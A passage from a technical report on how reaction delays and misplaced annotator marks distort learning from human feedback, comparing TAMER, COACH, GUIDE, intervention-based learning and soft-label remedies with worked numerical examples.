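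Tolerance spans have two further weaknesses. First, a margin of a step or two covers annotators who mean the same event but place it slightly differently, but not those who disagree because one marks the cause and another marks the symptom five steps later. Second, in the *SearchAuditor* dataset, only one annotator labelled each run, after a language model had suggested where to look. The span records what that person considered acceptable, so we don't know whether a second person would have chosen a step inside it.

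Majority voting works best when annotators' mistakes are scattered. If each of three annotators has an independent 66% chance of finding the right step, at least two of them will find it 73% of the time, and most of the remaining cases will have no majority. But if two annotators mark the visible symptom, they outvote the one who traced the cause. Dropping the cases without a majority makes the task look more clear-cut than it is, as happened with the *TRAJDEBUG* coding runs. Cases can also be filtered before people check them. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), two people agreed on over 95% of error positions in reasoning about audio recordings, but they were checking a sample of cases on which two language models had already agreed.

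Adjudication keeps the difficult cases by having someone decide them. Yeadon and colleagues used their lead author, who also consulted language models, and hid whether each proposed label came from a person or an AI so that the adjudicator could not favour either. This one person decided the labels for 42 of the 237 solutions, including 16 of the 24 that reached the right answer but contained an error. A discussion that continues until everyone agrees spreads the responsibility, but because the process requires unanimity, the agreement is not evidence that another group would have reached the same conclusion.

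In the medical study, researchers accepted a physician's correction to a label only if at least two of three language models supported it. They excluded 1,600 of 14,982 candidates because the corrections failed this vote. Some of those corrections were surely mistakes, but the excluded cases may also include errors that current models miss but doctors can see.

Zheng and colleagues then trained reward models with and without the physicians' review. The review raised the reward models' detection rate for wrong steps by 6.55 percentage points, but did not reliably improve their ability to find the first error. This may be because the researchers had inserted the errors themselves and already knew roughly where they were. The public dataset keeps the physicians' original labels and the models' votes, so other researchers can examine where the physicians and models disagreed.

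## How do live-feedback methods correct for reaction time?

In live feedback, a trainer watches an agent and presses one button for good behaviour and another for bad while the agent keeps acting. Each press marks a behaviour that has already happened, because the trainer has to notice the behaviour, judge it and move a finger. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) gives a typical delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. A fast agent can take a dozen more actions in that time, so the training program needs a rule for assigning each press to earlier actions.

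Suppose each step of the dropped-cup episode lasts 0.2 seconds. The grip slips during step 8, between 1.4 and 1.6 seconds after the start. The trainer presses "bad" at 2.0 seconds, just as step 10 ends.

### A probability for each past step

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced a method called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which treats the delay as random. Let $f(x)$ be the probability density of a delay of $x$ seconds. A press arrives at time $T^h$, and some earlier step ran from $T^s$ to $T^e$. If the press was about that step, the delay was at least $T^h - T^e$ and at most $T^h - T^s$. The step's credit is the probability of a delay in that range:

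$$c = \int_{T^h - T^e}^{T^h - T^s} f(x)\,dx$$

There are no gaps between steps, so the credits for one press add up to 1, as long as the episode began long enough before the press.

A common choice for $f$ is a uniform distribution. If every delay from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds is equally likely, a press at 2.0 seconds refers to something that happened between 1.2 and 1.8 seconds. Steps 7, 8 and 9 fill that window exactly, so each gets a third of the credit. If the trainer had pressed a tenth of a second later, steps 8 and 9 would still get a third each, but steps 7 and 10 would get a sixth each. With steps of 0.05 seconds, the original window contains twelve steps and each gets a twelfth, because the same uncertainty about the trainer's timing now covers more actions.

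This rule uses only timing, which amounts to assuming that every moment was equally likely to provoke a press, whatever the robot was doing. Someone who watched the recording would put far more than a third of the blame on the slip. TAMER relies on repetition instead. Over many episodes, the slip should keep falling inside the window while the actions around it vary.

### Splitting the label or weighting the loss

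TAMER uses the presses to train a model $\hat{h}(s,a)$, which predicts the trainer's feedback for taking action $a$ in state $s$. In one version, each step's label is the sum of the presses that might refer to it, each multiplied by the step's share of the credit for that press. If steps 7, 8 and 9 each get a third of the credit for a single press of −1, each gets a label of −1/3.

*Deep TAMER* (2017), which brought neural networks to the method, gives each step the full label and uses the credit to weight the loss:

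$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k c_k\,\big(H - \hat{h}(s_k, a_k)\big)^2$$

Here $H$ is the press, and $c_k$ is the credit of step $k$. The model learns to predict −1 for all three steps, but each counts for only a third as much as a step whose label is certain. (A further version of TAMER requires the predictions for the credited steps, weighted by their credit, to add up to the press.)

Splitting makes the label depend on step length. The slip gets −1/3 with 0.2-second steps and −1/12 with 0.05-second steps, while the target in the weighted loss is −1 in both cases. But split labels also add up, so a trainer who presses three times in quick succession over a serious mistake roughly triples the blame. In the weighted loss, the extra presses only pull the prediction more strongly towards −1.

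The two versions also differ in how they treat steps that get no feedback. Suppose the robot carries the cup the same way in ten episodes, slips immediately afterwards in one of them, and the trainer presses only for the slip. With split labels, the carrying gets −1/3 once. If the program labels the other nine occasions 0, the average is −1/30, a tenth of the slip's −1/3. The weighted loss ignores steps without credit, so the only label the carrying gets is −1, the same as the slip. A trainer using the weighted loss therefore needs to praise ordinary good behaviour as well, to offset blame that falls on the wrong step.

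Once TAMER has its model, it chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback and ignores later consequences. According to lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, it does this because the trainer already has the long-term effects in mind, so a press can count as a full judgement of the behaviour.

### A press as a comparison with current behaviour

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) introduces COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), an algorithm that instead treats a press as an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better or worse an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. It does this because people's feedback in the paper's experiments depended on the agent's current policy. For example, a trainer might praise a clumsy robot for lifting the cup at all, then stop once it does so reliably.

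This matters because trainers usually give less praise over time. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) note in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that trainers in several TAMER studies gave plenty of feedback early on and very little later. COACH changes nothing when the trainer doesn't press, so the robot keeps lifting the cup. In a version of TAMER that labels silence as 0, the predicted feedback for lifting the cup falls, although nothing is wrong with the lift.

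COACH has no model of the trainer's feedback. Each press changes the policy directly, through a fading record of recent actions called an eligibility trace:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_{t-d} \mid s_{t-d}), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha H e$$

Moving the policy's parameters $\theta$ along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta$ makes an action more likely. The trace $e$ adds up these gradients for actions taken at least $d$ steps ago, to allow for reaction time. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly older actions fade, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. A negative press makes the actions in the trace less likely. COACH keeps several traces with different values of $\lambda$, and either the trainer or the strength of the feedback determines which one it uses.

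The simplest correction is a constant shift. In Zhang, Ji and colleagues' *GUIDE* (2024), the trainer rates the agent continuously by moving a mouse over a scale, and the program shifts every rating earlier by a fixed amount of time. The table below shows how the three corrections would divide the press made at the end of step 10. The trace uses $d = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, and the constant shift is also two steps.

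| Correction | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 | Step 8 | Step 9 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER, uniform delay | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| COACH, fading trace | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant shift | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The trace allows for a trainer who reacts more slowly than expected, and it also assigns some of the blame to earlier actions that may have led to the mistake. The update does not separate these two effects. If the trainer takes longer than $d$ steps to react, the mistake is still in the trace with a reduced weight, but if the trainer is faster, the mistake isn't in the trace yet and gets no blame. It is therefore safer to set $d$ too low than too high.

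Later work changed how COACH uses its traces. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) adapted COACH to neural networks by storing short windows of experience and averaging the traces over a random sample of them. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that COACH can behave sub-optimally even when feedback measures the advantage. The original paper had claimed only that COACH reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. Shah and colleagues proved that their variant converges whether the feedback represents an advantage, a reward or a judgement of the policy.

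### How much does the assumed delay matter?

In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of delay with a simulated trainer, whose delay they could control exactly. An agent had to find the goal in an 8-by-8 maze. The trainer gave +1 when the agent moved closer to the goal and −1 otherwise. In the delayed condition, this feedback arrived immediately 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time.

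One agent added the feedback to the task's own reward at the step when it arrived, so 70% of the delayed feedback went to the wrong step. This agent did better than one that received no feedback when there were no delays, but only about as well when there were. Arakawa and colleagues warn that ignoring the delay can make feedback harmful, though it did not in this maze.

Their own agent assumed that delays of zero, one and two steps were equally likely. This was slightly wrong, since the true distribution covered the same three delays but averaged 0.8 steps instead of 1. The agent still learned faster than the others. Some of its advantage probably came from keeping its predictions of human feedback separate from its estimates of the task's reward and gradually relying on those predictions less, which the agent that ignored delays did not do. The correction evidently doesn't have to be exact,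 but the experiment doesn't show how far off it can be.

A bigger difference in the assumed delay can matter a great deal. According to Poole and Lee, Deep TAMER learned the Atari game *Bowling* well with a uniform distribution from 0.28 to 4 seconds, but did far worse with a gamma distribution with parameters 2 and 0.28. (The GUIDE paper gives the lower end of the uniform window as 0.2 seconds.) If 0.28 is the gamma distribution's scale in seconds, it did worse despite having an average delay of 0.56 seconds, which sounds more realistic than the uniform window's 2.14 seconds.

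One likely reason is that a trainer watching a bowling ball waits to see where it goes, so reaction time is only a small part of the delay. GUIDE's trials on a modified version of the same game fit this explanation, since moving the ratings back by 2 seconds gave the best match. A drawback of the wide window is that, with steps of 0.2 seconds, it spreads each press over about 19 steps, each with roughly 5% of the credit.

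Zhang and colleagues also compared GUIDE with an updated Deep TAMER on two maze tasks, finding a treasure and catching a hiding opponent. Averaged over all 50 trainers, GUIDE's success rate was up to 40 percentage points higher. But GUIDE also received the task's own reward, which Deep TAMER did not, so the result is little evidence of which method handles delay better. The delay settings also differed. GUIDE moved the ratings back by 1 second, while Deep TAMER credited actions from 0.2 to 1 second before the feedback. If the trainers' clicks were as slow as their mouse movements, Deep TAMER mostly credited actions that came after the ones the trainers were judging.

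### One delay for everyone

The delays in GUIDE came from preliminary trials in which the researchers were the trainers. They acknowledge that reaction times differ between people, but they used the same delays for all 50 participants.

Reaction time may affect how well people train agents. Before training an agent, each participant took a reflex test, clicking as soon as a screen turned from yellow to green. Participants with faster reflexes tended to train better agents in the hide-and-seek task. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these participants' feedback matched the agent's actions more closely. But a constant shift of 1 second should favour people whose delay is close to 1 second, rather than the fastest. Fast participants may have been more consistent. They may also have been better at such tasks generally, since results on other cognitive tests also predicted how well the agents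 did.

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reused the GUIDE data to address a different inconsistency. A trainer may praise an agent for exploring at first, then criticise the same behaviour later, when they expect more. Ji and Chen therefore compared only ratings from the same 5-second window. Each window contains ten short clips, which make 45 pairs. In each pair, the higher-rated clip counts as preferred, but if the ratings differ by less than 5% of the full range, the pair counts as a tie.

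Reward models trained on these comparisons led to better agents than GUIDE's in all three tasks when the feedback came from the 15 trainers who scored highest on the cognitive tests. When it came from all 50 trainers, the agents were slightly worse than GUIDE's at finding the treasure. Letting the 50 trainers' reward models vote on each comparison gave the best results for both groups.

Short windows compensate for slow changes in a trainer's standards, but they don't correct for reaction time. If a rating refers to an action from a second earlier, the comparison can still favour the wrong clip. Ji and Chen suggest using a warm-up session to set each person's window length and tie threshold. The same session could measure reaction time if the agent made a few obvious mistakes at known moments and the program recorded how long the person's rating took to drop. Unlike a reflex test, this would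 include the time the person needs to judge what they see.

Another option is to collect feedback afterwards, which avoids the reaction delay. In Zhang, Narcomey and colleagues' *Self-Annotation Methods for Aligning Implicit and Explicit Human Feedback in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), people posed for a robot photographer and later rated each of its actions on video. Like the DeepMind raters, they could label the exact action they meant. But they had to remember what they had thought at the time, and how long they waited affected how difficult they found the labelling. The robot also can't learn from such labels until the person has stopped to provide them.

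Brain signals could shorten the delay. When people see an error, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response, with a negative peak 0.08 to 0.3 seconds after the event and a positive peak at 0.2 to 0.5 seconds. A program that detects this response doesn't have to wait for a button press. However, detection is unreliable and varies from person to person. Poole and Lee consider it unsettled whether brain signals provide faster and more consistent feedback than buttons.

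### Reactions that come before the event

All these corrections assume that feedback follows behaviour. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, looked for reactions both before and after an event. They filmed the faces of 17 people watching a simulated taxi whose earnings affected their pay. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. Without seeing the game, two of the researchers then marked when each facial expression or head movement began.

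Certain reactions, such as frowns and nods, most often began about 1.5 seconds after an event, but across all types of reaction, people were likely to react at any time from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after it. The researchers used this range to set the limits of a random search for the best settings for a model that predicts the event from the viewer's face. The best settings used only video from the event onwards. The resulting model ranked the three types of event by value better than chance.

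This is only weak evidence that earlier reactions contain nothing useful. The search varied many other settings at the same time, and the dataset was small. Some early reactions may also have been late reactions to the previous event. But anticipation is plausible in this game, because viewers could often see the taxi heading for a parked car.

Trainers can also deliberately press a button before an action happens. In a study of people training a simulated robot, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal found that trainers sometimes used rewards to encourage what the robot was about to do. TAMER's credit rule cannot represent this if $f$ covers only positive delays. Suppose the robot is standing beside the cup, and the trainer presses "good" 0.3 seconds before it reaches out, meaning "yes, pick it up". With delays of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, the credit goes to standing still, which is what the robot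 was doing between 0.5 and 1.1 seconds before it reached out. A longer window doesn't help, because it only extends further into the past.

Reaction time is less of a problem when the trainer anticipates a mistake. If the trainer presses "bad" as the robot swings the cup towards a door frame, the feedback applies to the movement towards the frame, which is often what should be penalised.

The credit rule could allow negative delays. A uniform distribution over the range that Cui and colleagues observed would cover 6.4 seconds, or 32 steps of 0.2 seconds, and give each step about 3% of the credit. The program would also have to wait 2.8 seconds after each press to finish assigning the credit.

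Thomaz and Breazeal let trainers give advice about actions in addition to rewards, and Li and colleagues report that this further improved the agent's performance. With a separate channel for advice, the program doesn't have to infer from the timing whether a press concerns the past or the future. This works only for deliberate feedback, because people who wince at a crash they see coming don't choose a channel for that reaction.

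## How does a misplaced mark distort the learned reward?

Some marks remain on the wrong step even after correction for reaction time. Marks that people place without time pressure can also be misplaced, since pairs of trained readers named the same first error in only 43% of comparisons. The damage depends on how the training program uses the mark. The calculations below show the effect of a misplaced mark on a reward fitted to each step, a first-error label and a comparison between moments. They are original to this report but use loss functions from published papers.

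### Blame that falls on the recovery

Take a program that predicts the trainer's feedback for each state and action, and that attaches every press to the step on which it arrives, without correcting for delay. Let $r_t$ be the feedback that step $t$ deserves, and let $f(d)$ be the probability that the feedback comes $d$ steps late. Presses that arrive on the same step add up, and a step with no press gets a label of 0. If the program minimises the squared error, it learns the average label for each state and action:

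$$\hat r(s,a) = \sum_{d \ge 0} f(d)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_{t-d} \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right]$$

This is an average of what the current and earlier steps deserved, weighted by the probability of each delay, assuming the delay doesn't depend on what the robot did.

This example uses the delays that Arakawa and colleagues gave their simulated trainer: none 30% of the time, one step 60% and two steps 10%. Suppose the robot's grip slips, which deserves −1, and on the next step it tightens its fingers in time to save the cup, which deserves +1. Every other step deserves 0. The last column shows the result if the program splits each press equally between the step on which it arrives and the two steps before.

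| Step | Deserved | Learned, no correction | Learned, press split over three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying, two steps before the slip | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Carrying, one step before the slip | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Grip slips | −1 | −0.30 | −0.03 |
| Fingers tighten | +1 | −0.30 | +0.10 |
| Carrying, one step after the rescue | 0 | +0.50 | +0.20 |
| Carrying, two steps after the rescue | 0 | +0.10 | +0.03 |

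Without a correction, the slip and the rescue get the same reward. Most of the blame for the slip goes to the rescue, and the praise for the rescue goes to the uneventful step that follows.

More data will fix some of these errors. The robot carries things all the time, mostly nowhere near a slip. If only one carrying step in 50 comes straight after a rescue, the undeserved 0.50 shrinks to an average of 0.01. But the robot tightens its fingers only after a slip, so every example of tightening gets the same misplaced blame, and more data doesn't improve the average.

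Splitting each press ranks the rescue above the slip again, but only by 0.13, when the true difference is 2. Even if the program split each press using the exact delay probabilities, the slip would get −0.22 and the rescue +0.22. The praise and the blame mostly cancel when the program spreads them out, because they belong to neighbouring steps.

### A first-error label in the wrong place

In the earlier solution about the train, step 4 says that 4 × 60 = 260 and step 5 concludes that the train goes 260 km. A step 6 could then subtract 260 from the 400 km length of the line to find how far is left. The program labels the steps before the mark as right and the marked step as wrong, and leaves any later steps unlabelled.

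| Mark | Step 3 (sound) | Step 4 (the error) | Step 5 | Step 6 (valid subtraction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On step 4, correct | Right | Wrong | No label | No label |
| On step 6, late | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| On step 3, early | Wrong | No label | No label | No label |

The late mark trains the reward model to treat the error as correct. It may also label a valid step as wrong, depending on whether a correct subtraction from a wrong number counts as an error. The early mark labels a sound step as wrong and leaves the error unlabelled.

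Suppose annotators mark a common type of arithmetic slip at the correct step 70% of the time, too late 20% of the time and too early 10% of the time. Early marks leave the slip unlabelled, while late marks label it "right". The model therefore learns from the remaining 90% of cases, two ninths of which are labelled "right", and will assign a 22% probability that such a step is correct, when the true figure is zero. If the annotators were early 20% of the time and late 10%, the model would assign 12.5%.

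Early marks put false labels on sound steps just before an error. A reward model that scores each step without seeing what comes next can't tell those steps from similar ones in correct solutions. Correct solutions are often plentiful, so their labels dilute the false ones. Late marks aren't offset in this way. When every mark is exact, no labelled step follows an error, so the model's only examples of reasoning that continues from a mistake come from late marks, and in all of them the mistake is labelled "right".

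A reward model that lowers its score too late can still rank finished solutions, because a low score at step 6 counts against a solution about as much as a low score at step 4. But in a search that scores partial solutions, the delay would lead the program to keep extending a solution that had already gone wrong.

### Comparing moments on either side of the mark

The method in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* learns from pairs of moments in one episode. The dropped-cup episode has 21 moments (steps 0 to 20), which make 210 pairs. The grip slips at step 8, but the rater marks step 10.

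| Earlier moment | Later moment | Pairs | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 10 to 20 | 88 | The later moment is worse (true) |
| 8 or 9 | 10 to 20 | 22 | The later moment is worse (false, the cup had already slipped) |
| 0 to 7 | 8 or 9 | 16 | The two moments are equally good (false, the slip lies between them) |
| Same side of both slip and mark, or 8 with 9 | | 84 | The two moments are equally good (true) |

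The program pulls unmarked pairs towards equal utility, so besides losing the information in the 16 missed pairs, it trains the model to assign the same utility to a secure cup and a slipping one.

Of the 210 pairs, 172 (82%) carry the right signal. Even so, the utility that best fits all 210 drops at step 10 and nowhere else. The 88 correctly ordered pairs fit a drop at step 8, 9 or 10 equally well, and the best fit is at step 10 because of the 38 wrong pairs.

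In general, if the mark is $k$ steps from the event and the episode has $N$ moments, $k(N-k)$ pairs are wrong, whether the mark is early or late. A mark at step 6 would also give 38 wrong pairs, and a mark five steps from the event would give 80.

Without discounting, the timing error changes when the penalty arrives but not its size, because the episode's total reward is the same wherever the drop occurs.

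### Late penalties can be traced, early ones can't

A policy can still learn the right action from a mistimed penalty if the learner credits each action with later rewards, as RLIF does with takeovers. Suppose the robot chooses at step 8 between a loose grip, which always slips, and a firm one, which never does. A slip brings a penalty of 1 at step 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loose grip has a value of $-0.99^2 = -0.98$ and the firm grip has a value of 0, so the robot learns to grip firmly.

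If the penalty is placed at step 6 instead, it comes before the robot chooses its grip, so both grips have a value of 0. The learner can only attribute the penalty to what the robot did up to step 6. This is useful if the robot was already moving too fast. But if it was carrying the cup normally, and one in 20 carrying steps comes two steps before a slip, the fitted reward gives every carrying step a penalty of 0.05 and the loose grip no extra penalty.

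A learner that uses only immediate reward, as TAMER does, goes wrong in both cases. The late penalty teaches it to avoid whatever it did at step 10, and the early one teaches it to avoid whatever it did at step 6. For such a learner, the trainer should try to correct for the delay accurately on average. For a learner that also credits actions with later rewards, correcting too little for the delay is safer than correcting too much.

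The advantage of late penalties depends partly on the robot being unable to avoid the penalty between the error and the mark. This condition can easily fail with a learned reward model. Suppose the training data contains many penalties on "cup tilting, fingers tightening" but none on "cup tilting, fingers opening", because no robot ever let go. The model may then give letting go a better score, and the policy will learn to drop the cup. To prevent this, the model has to penalise the tilting itself, whatever the robot does in response.

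The episode also has to last until the marked step. If the cup smashes at step 9 and the recording stops there, a press meant for step 10 has no step to mark. The failures that end an episode fastest are often the worst ones, so a program that discards these presses will lose many of the penalties that matter most. A simple fix is to move any press that falls after the end of the episode to the final step.

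Finally, the learning algorithm must be able to carry the penalty back to the earlier action. Sarkar, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that delaying rewards by up to eight steps, even by a fixed amount, stopped deep Q-learning from learning two Atari games. Late marks can therefore still do harm, although the asymmetry is a reason to prefer them to early ones.

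### When the supervisor takes over late

A late takeover also teaches a robot that copies the corrections to recover from trouble but not to avoid it, as happened with the car that learned emergency braking.

In *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning*, Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2020) dealt with this by changing the actions recorded just before the supervisor stepped in. Their program trains a simulated car and keeps the last $M$ steps in memory. When the supervisor takes over, the program replaces the actions in those steps with a gradual transition from what the car was doing $M$ steps ago to what the supervisor does now. If the car was steering straight ahead four steps ago and the supervisor turns the wheel to 0.4, the program records 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for the steps in between, as if the supervisor had started to turn earlier. The method assumes that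 the car was still driving well $M$ steps ago. It also suits steering better than braking, which in their set-up was either on or off.

Their other idea was to have one part of the policy predict where the car should be $k$ steps from now and another part pick the action that gets it there. A late correction spoils the actions just before it, but if the car is back on course $k$ steps later, that destination is still a good target. The team tried five values of $k$ in a driving simulator that recorded four frames a second, and $k=5$, or 1.25 seconds, worked best. With $k=1$ the policy only reacted, and with values above 5 it had trouble finding actions that would reach such distant targets. Combining the two ideas gave the longest drives between interventions.

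Both remedies change what the policy copies. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, instead learn a cost for the robot's own actions, and they ask the supervisor how late each takeover was. "Delay" has an unusual meaning in their method, Learning from Delayed Interventions. They assume that the supervisor keeps a mental tally of the robot's recent errors and takes over when the tally exceeds a tolerance $\alpha$:

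$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c^*(s_i,a_i) > \alpha$$

Here $c^*$ is the supervisor's own sense of how bad each action is, and $w$ is the number of past steps that count, for example 30. A distracted or trusting supervisor has a high $\alpha$ and so tends to step in later.

In the driving tests, a human expert rated each takeover on a four-point scale. A 1 meant the car had made a minor mistake, such as slowing down slightly. A 2 meant a serious mistake, such as one that would lead to a crash within ten steps. A 3 meant only immediate action could save the car. A 4 meant the car had already crashed or the takeover came too late to prevent a crash. The scale measures how bad the situation had become rather than how long the expert waited, so a sudden swerve could earn a 3 even if the expert reacted at once.

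The ratings determine which stretches of driving the program can compare. Suppose stretch $A$ ended in a takeover at tolerance $\alpha_A$, and stretch $B$ passed without one at tolerance $\alpha_B$. If $\alpha_A \ge \alpha_B$, then $A$ must contain more error than $B$, because $A$ exceeded a limit at least as high as the one $B$ stayed within. If $\alpha_A < \alpha_B$, the program can't tell which contains more error, because a strict supervisor may interrupt driving that a lax one would tolerate. The program fits a cost $c(s,a)$ to these comparisons with the same formula that other methods use for preferences between episodes.

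Only the total cost of each stretch enters that formula, so the comparisons alone don't reveal which of the 30 steps was at fault. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a second loss. They take an action $a^*$ by the expert, add random noise $\epsilon$, and train the cost to equal the size of the noise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{expert}} = \big(c(s, a^* + \epsilon) - \lVert\epsilon\rVert\big)^2$$

This gives the cost a scale and ties it to individual actions. Without it, the policy failed in 99% of episodes in the highway test. The policy learns to copy the expert wherever the expert was in control and to keep the cost low everywhere.

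The table gives the highway results. An episode counts as a failure if the car collides, leaves the road or drives on the wrong side.

| Training method | Distance (simulator units) | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Expert Intervention Learning | 130 | 1.00 |
| Human-gated DAgger | 510 | 0.85 |
| Delayed Interventions, inaccurate ratings | 706 | 0.58 |
| Delayed Interventions, no unsupervised driving | 833 | 0.50 |
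| Delayed Interventions, full method | 928 | 0.34 |

Expert Intervention Learning attributes each takeover to the states in a window before it. Zhu and colleagues tried treating everything in a 30-step window as bad. This worked poorly, as the first calculation above would predict, because a window that long includes plenty of good driving.

The full method also learned from episodes that nobody supervised, in which every failure automatically got a rating of 4, so that a crash is penalised even if it ends the episode. Without those episodes the failure rate was 0.50, which is a fairer comparison with human-gated DAgger's 0.85. The advantage was smaller on the other two driving tasks. Failures fell from 0.36 to 0.24 at a roundabout and from 0.45 to 0.40 at an intersection, where both methods completed the turn about half the time.

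The "inaccurate ratings" were the target tolerances that the experimental plan set for the expert before each episode. These targets rose as the policy improved. Using them in place of the expert's own ratings raised the failure rate from 0.34 to 0.58. So the ratings have to be reasonably accurate, but even poor ones were better than none.

A separate experiment tested how late takeovers affect plain imitation. It used a simulated humanoid robot that is too hard for a person to control, so a program acted as the expert and took over when its tolerance was exceeded. Human-gated DAgger, trained on equal amounts of expert data, earned an average reward of 4165 with low delays, 3714 with average delays and 3343 with high delays, a loss of about a fifth from low to high delays. Because it assigns no blame to the steps before a takeover, this loss reflects less useful demonstrations, not a distorted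 reward. On the high-delay data, Learning from Delayed Interventions earned 3863, recovering about 60% of the loss. A method that learned from ordinary preference comparisons earned 3739, but the gap between the two was small compared with the spread of the results.

### Letting the recording correct the mark

The delay in a mark doesn't have to be reported if it is obvious from the recording. In *Learning Time Series Detection Models from Temporally Imprecise Labels*, Adams and Marlin (2016) worked with volunteers who smoked while wearing a chest band that recorded their breathing. An observer pressed a button on a phone at every puff, and the program had to learn which breaths were puffs. Matching each press to the nearest breath works badly. In a simulation with timing errors about twice as spread out as the observers' real ones, this method labelled only 65% of the true puffs as puffs.

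Their model treats the time $z$ of each press as the time $t_i$ of some breath plus an error with an unknown average and spread:

$$z \sim \mathcal{N}(t_i + \beta,\ \sigma^2)$$

The model learns the average delay $\beta$, the spread $\sigma$ and the appearance of a puff together, by considering every way of matching presses to breaths in order. It also allows for missed and accidental presses. If puff-like breaths consistently occur about a second before the presses, the model can infer that the observer is about a second late.

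The same reasoning would help with the cup. Suppose the mark is on step 10, and delays of zero, one and two steps have probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Timing alone gives step 8 only a 10% chance of being the step the annotator meant. But if the recording suggests that the odds of a fault are 20 times as high at step 8 as at step 9 or 10, the weights become $0.1 \times 20 = 2$ for step 8, 0.6 for step 9 and 0.3 for step 10, which raises the chance for step 8 to 69%.

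On the observers' real presses, Adams and Marlin's model clearly beat nearest-breath matching. It also beat a method that assumed only that a group of neighbouring breaths contained a puff somewhere. It even beat a model trained on presses that researchers had realigned by hand, perhaps because the hand alignment contained mistakes, or because that model had to treat every unmarked puff as an ordinary breath.

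Sports video shows a drawback of relying on appearance. Tamura (2025), in *Towards Precise Action Spotting*, trained a model to find the exact frame of events such as a tennis serve. During training, each label can move to a nearby frame that looks more like the event, with a penalty that grows with the distance. Tamura tested this by adding random errors, with a standard deviation of two frames, to the training labels. On tennis, the method scored almost 20 points higher than existing methods at finding events to within one frame.

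Figure skating was harder, because it's often unclear which frame shows the start of a jump or spin. Given more freedom to move the labels, the model recognised the events more confidently but tended to place them too late. In one case the annotator had tagged a frame where the skater's leg might or might not have left the ice, and the model moved the label to a later frame where the skater was plainly in the air. A reward model with the same freedom could move a correct mark from the cause, a barely visible slip, to the symptom, an obviously tilting cup.

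A model can even learn when events happen without being given any times. In *Weakly-Supervised Temporal Localization via Occurrence Count Learning*, Schroeter, Sidorov and Marshall (2019) labelled each recording only with the number of drum hits or piano notes it contained, and their model learned to locate them about as well as models trained on exact times. But the decisive errors of a robot or a language model vary much more than drum hits do, so a count would probably not be enough to locate them.

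### Choosing a remedy

For first-error labels, a common remedy is to soften the labels near the mark. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) did this for marks placed using a language model. The model generates eight completions of the solution from each step, and the mark goes on the first step from which none reaches the right answer. Compared with human labels, these marks tended to come too early on problems that were hard for the model. They were more often late on problems that were easy for it, because it could correct an error and still reach the right answer.

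Ding and colleagues softened the labels on the two steps before the mark. In the train solution with a late mark on step 6, those are steps 4 and 5. Suppose two of the eight attempts from step 4 succeed, and the model solves the problem from scratch 80% of the time. The label for step 4 becomes $0.25/0.8 = 0.31$ instead of 1. Without softening, the reward model overfitted to the wrong labels. Softening every step also did badly.

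The resulting reward model scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, against 56.5 for one trained on PRM800K's human labels. The gain came entirely from the two easier sets of problems. On the two harder sets, the model wrongly flagged errors in about half of the error-free solutions. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* refines such automatic labels over several rounds.

Human marks don't come with a success rate for each step, but a trainer who knows how late annotators tend to be could use that instead. The usual loss is $-\ln P(j)$, where $P(j)$ is the reward model's probability that the first error is at the marked step $j$. To allow for late marks, the program could use

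$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sum_{k \ge 0} f(k)\,P(j-k)$$

where $f(k)$ is the probability that a mark comes $k$ steps late. I haven't seen this tried with human labels, but the arithmetic is encouraging. Give steps 1 to 5 of the train solution the probabilities from the earlier example and step 6 a 0.90 chance of being correct. Suppose 70% of marks are exact, 20% are one step late and 10% are two steps late. After a mark on step 6, this loss puts 83% of the blame on step 4, because the reward model already considers that step doubtful. The same feature is a weakness. If the reward model wrongly trusts step 4, it will explain the mark some other way and learn little from it.

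For comparisons between moments, the simplest remedy is to leave a gap. If the program skips every pair that includes step 8 or 9, the two moments before the mark, it loses 39 pairs from the cup episode, 38 of which were wrong. The remaining pairs show that the utility dropped somewhere between steps 7 and 10, and the program has to learn the exact step from other episodes. If the mark was accurate, the gap discards 39 good pairs out of 210, which seems acceptable when marks are often late. Qin and colleagues did the opposite and gave extra weight to pairs near the mark, but their annotators could place retry keypoints to within a fifth of a second.

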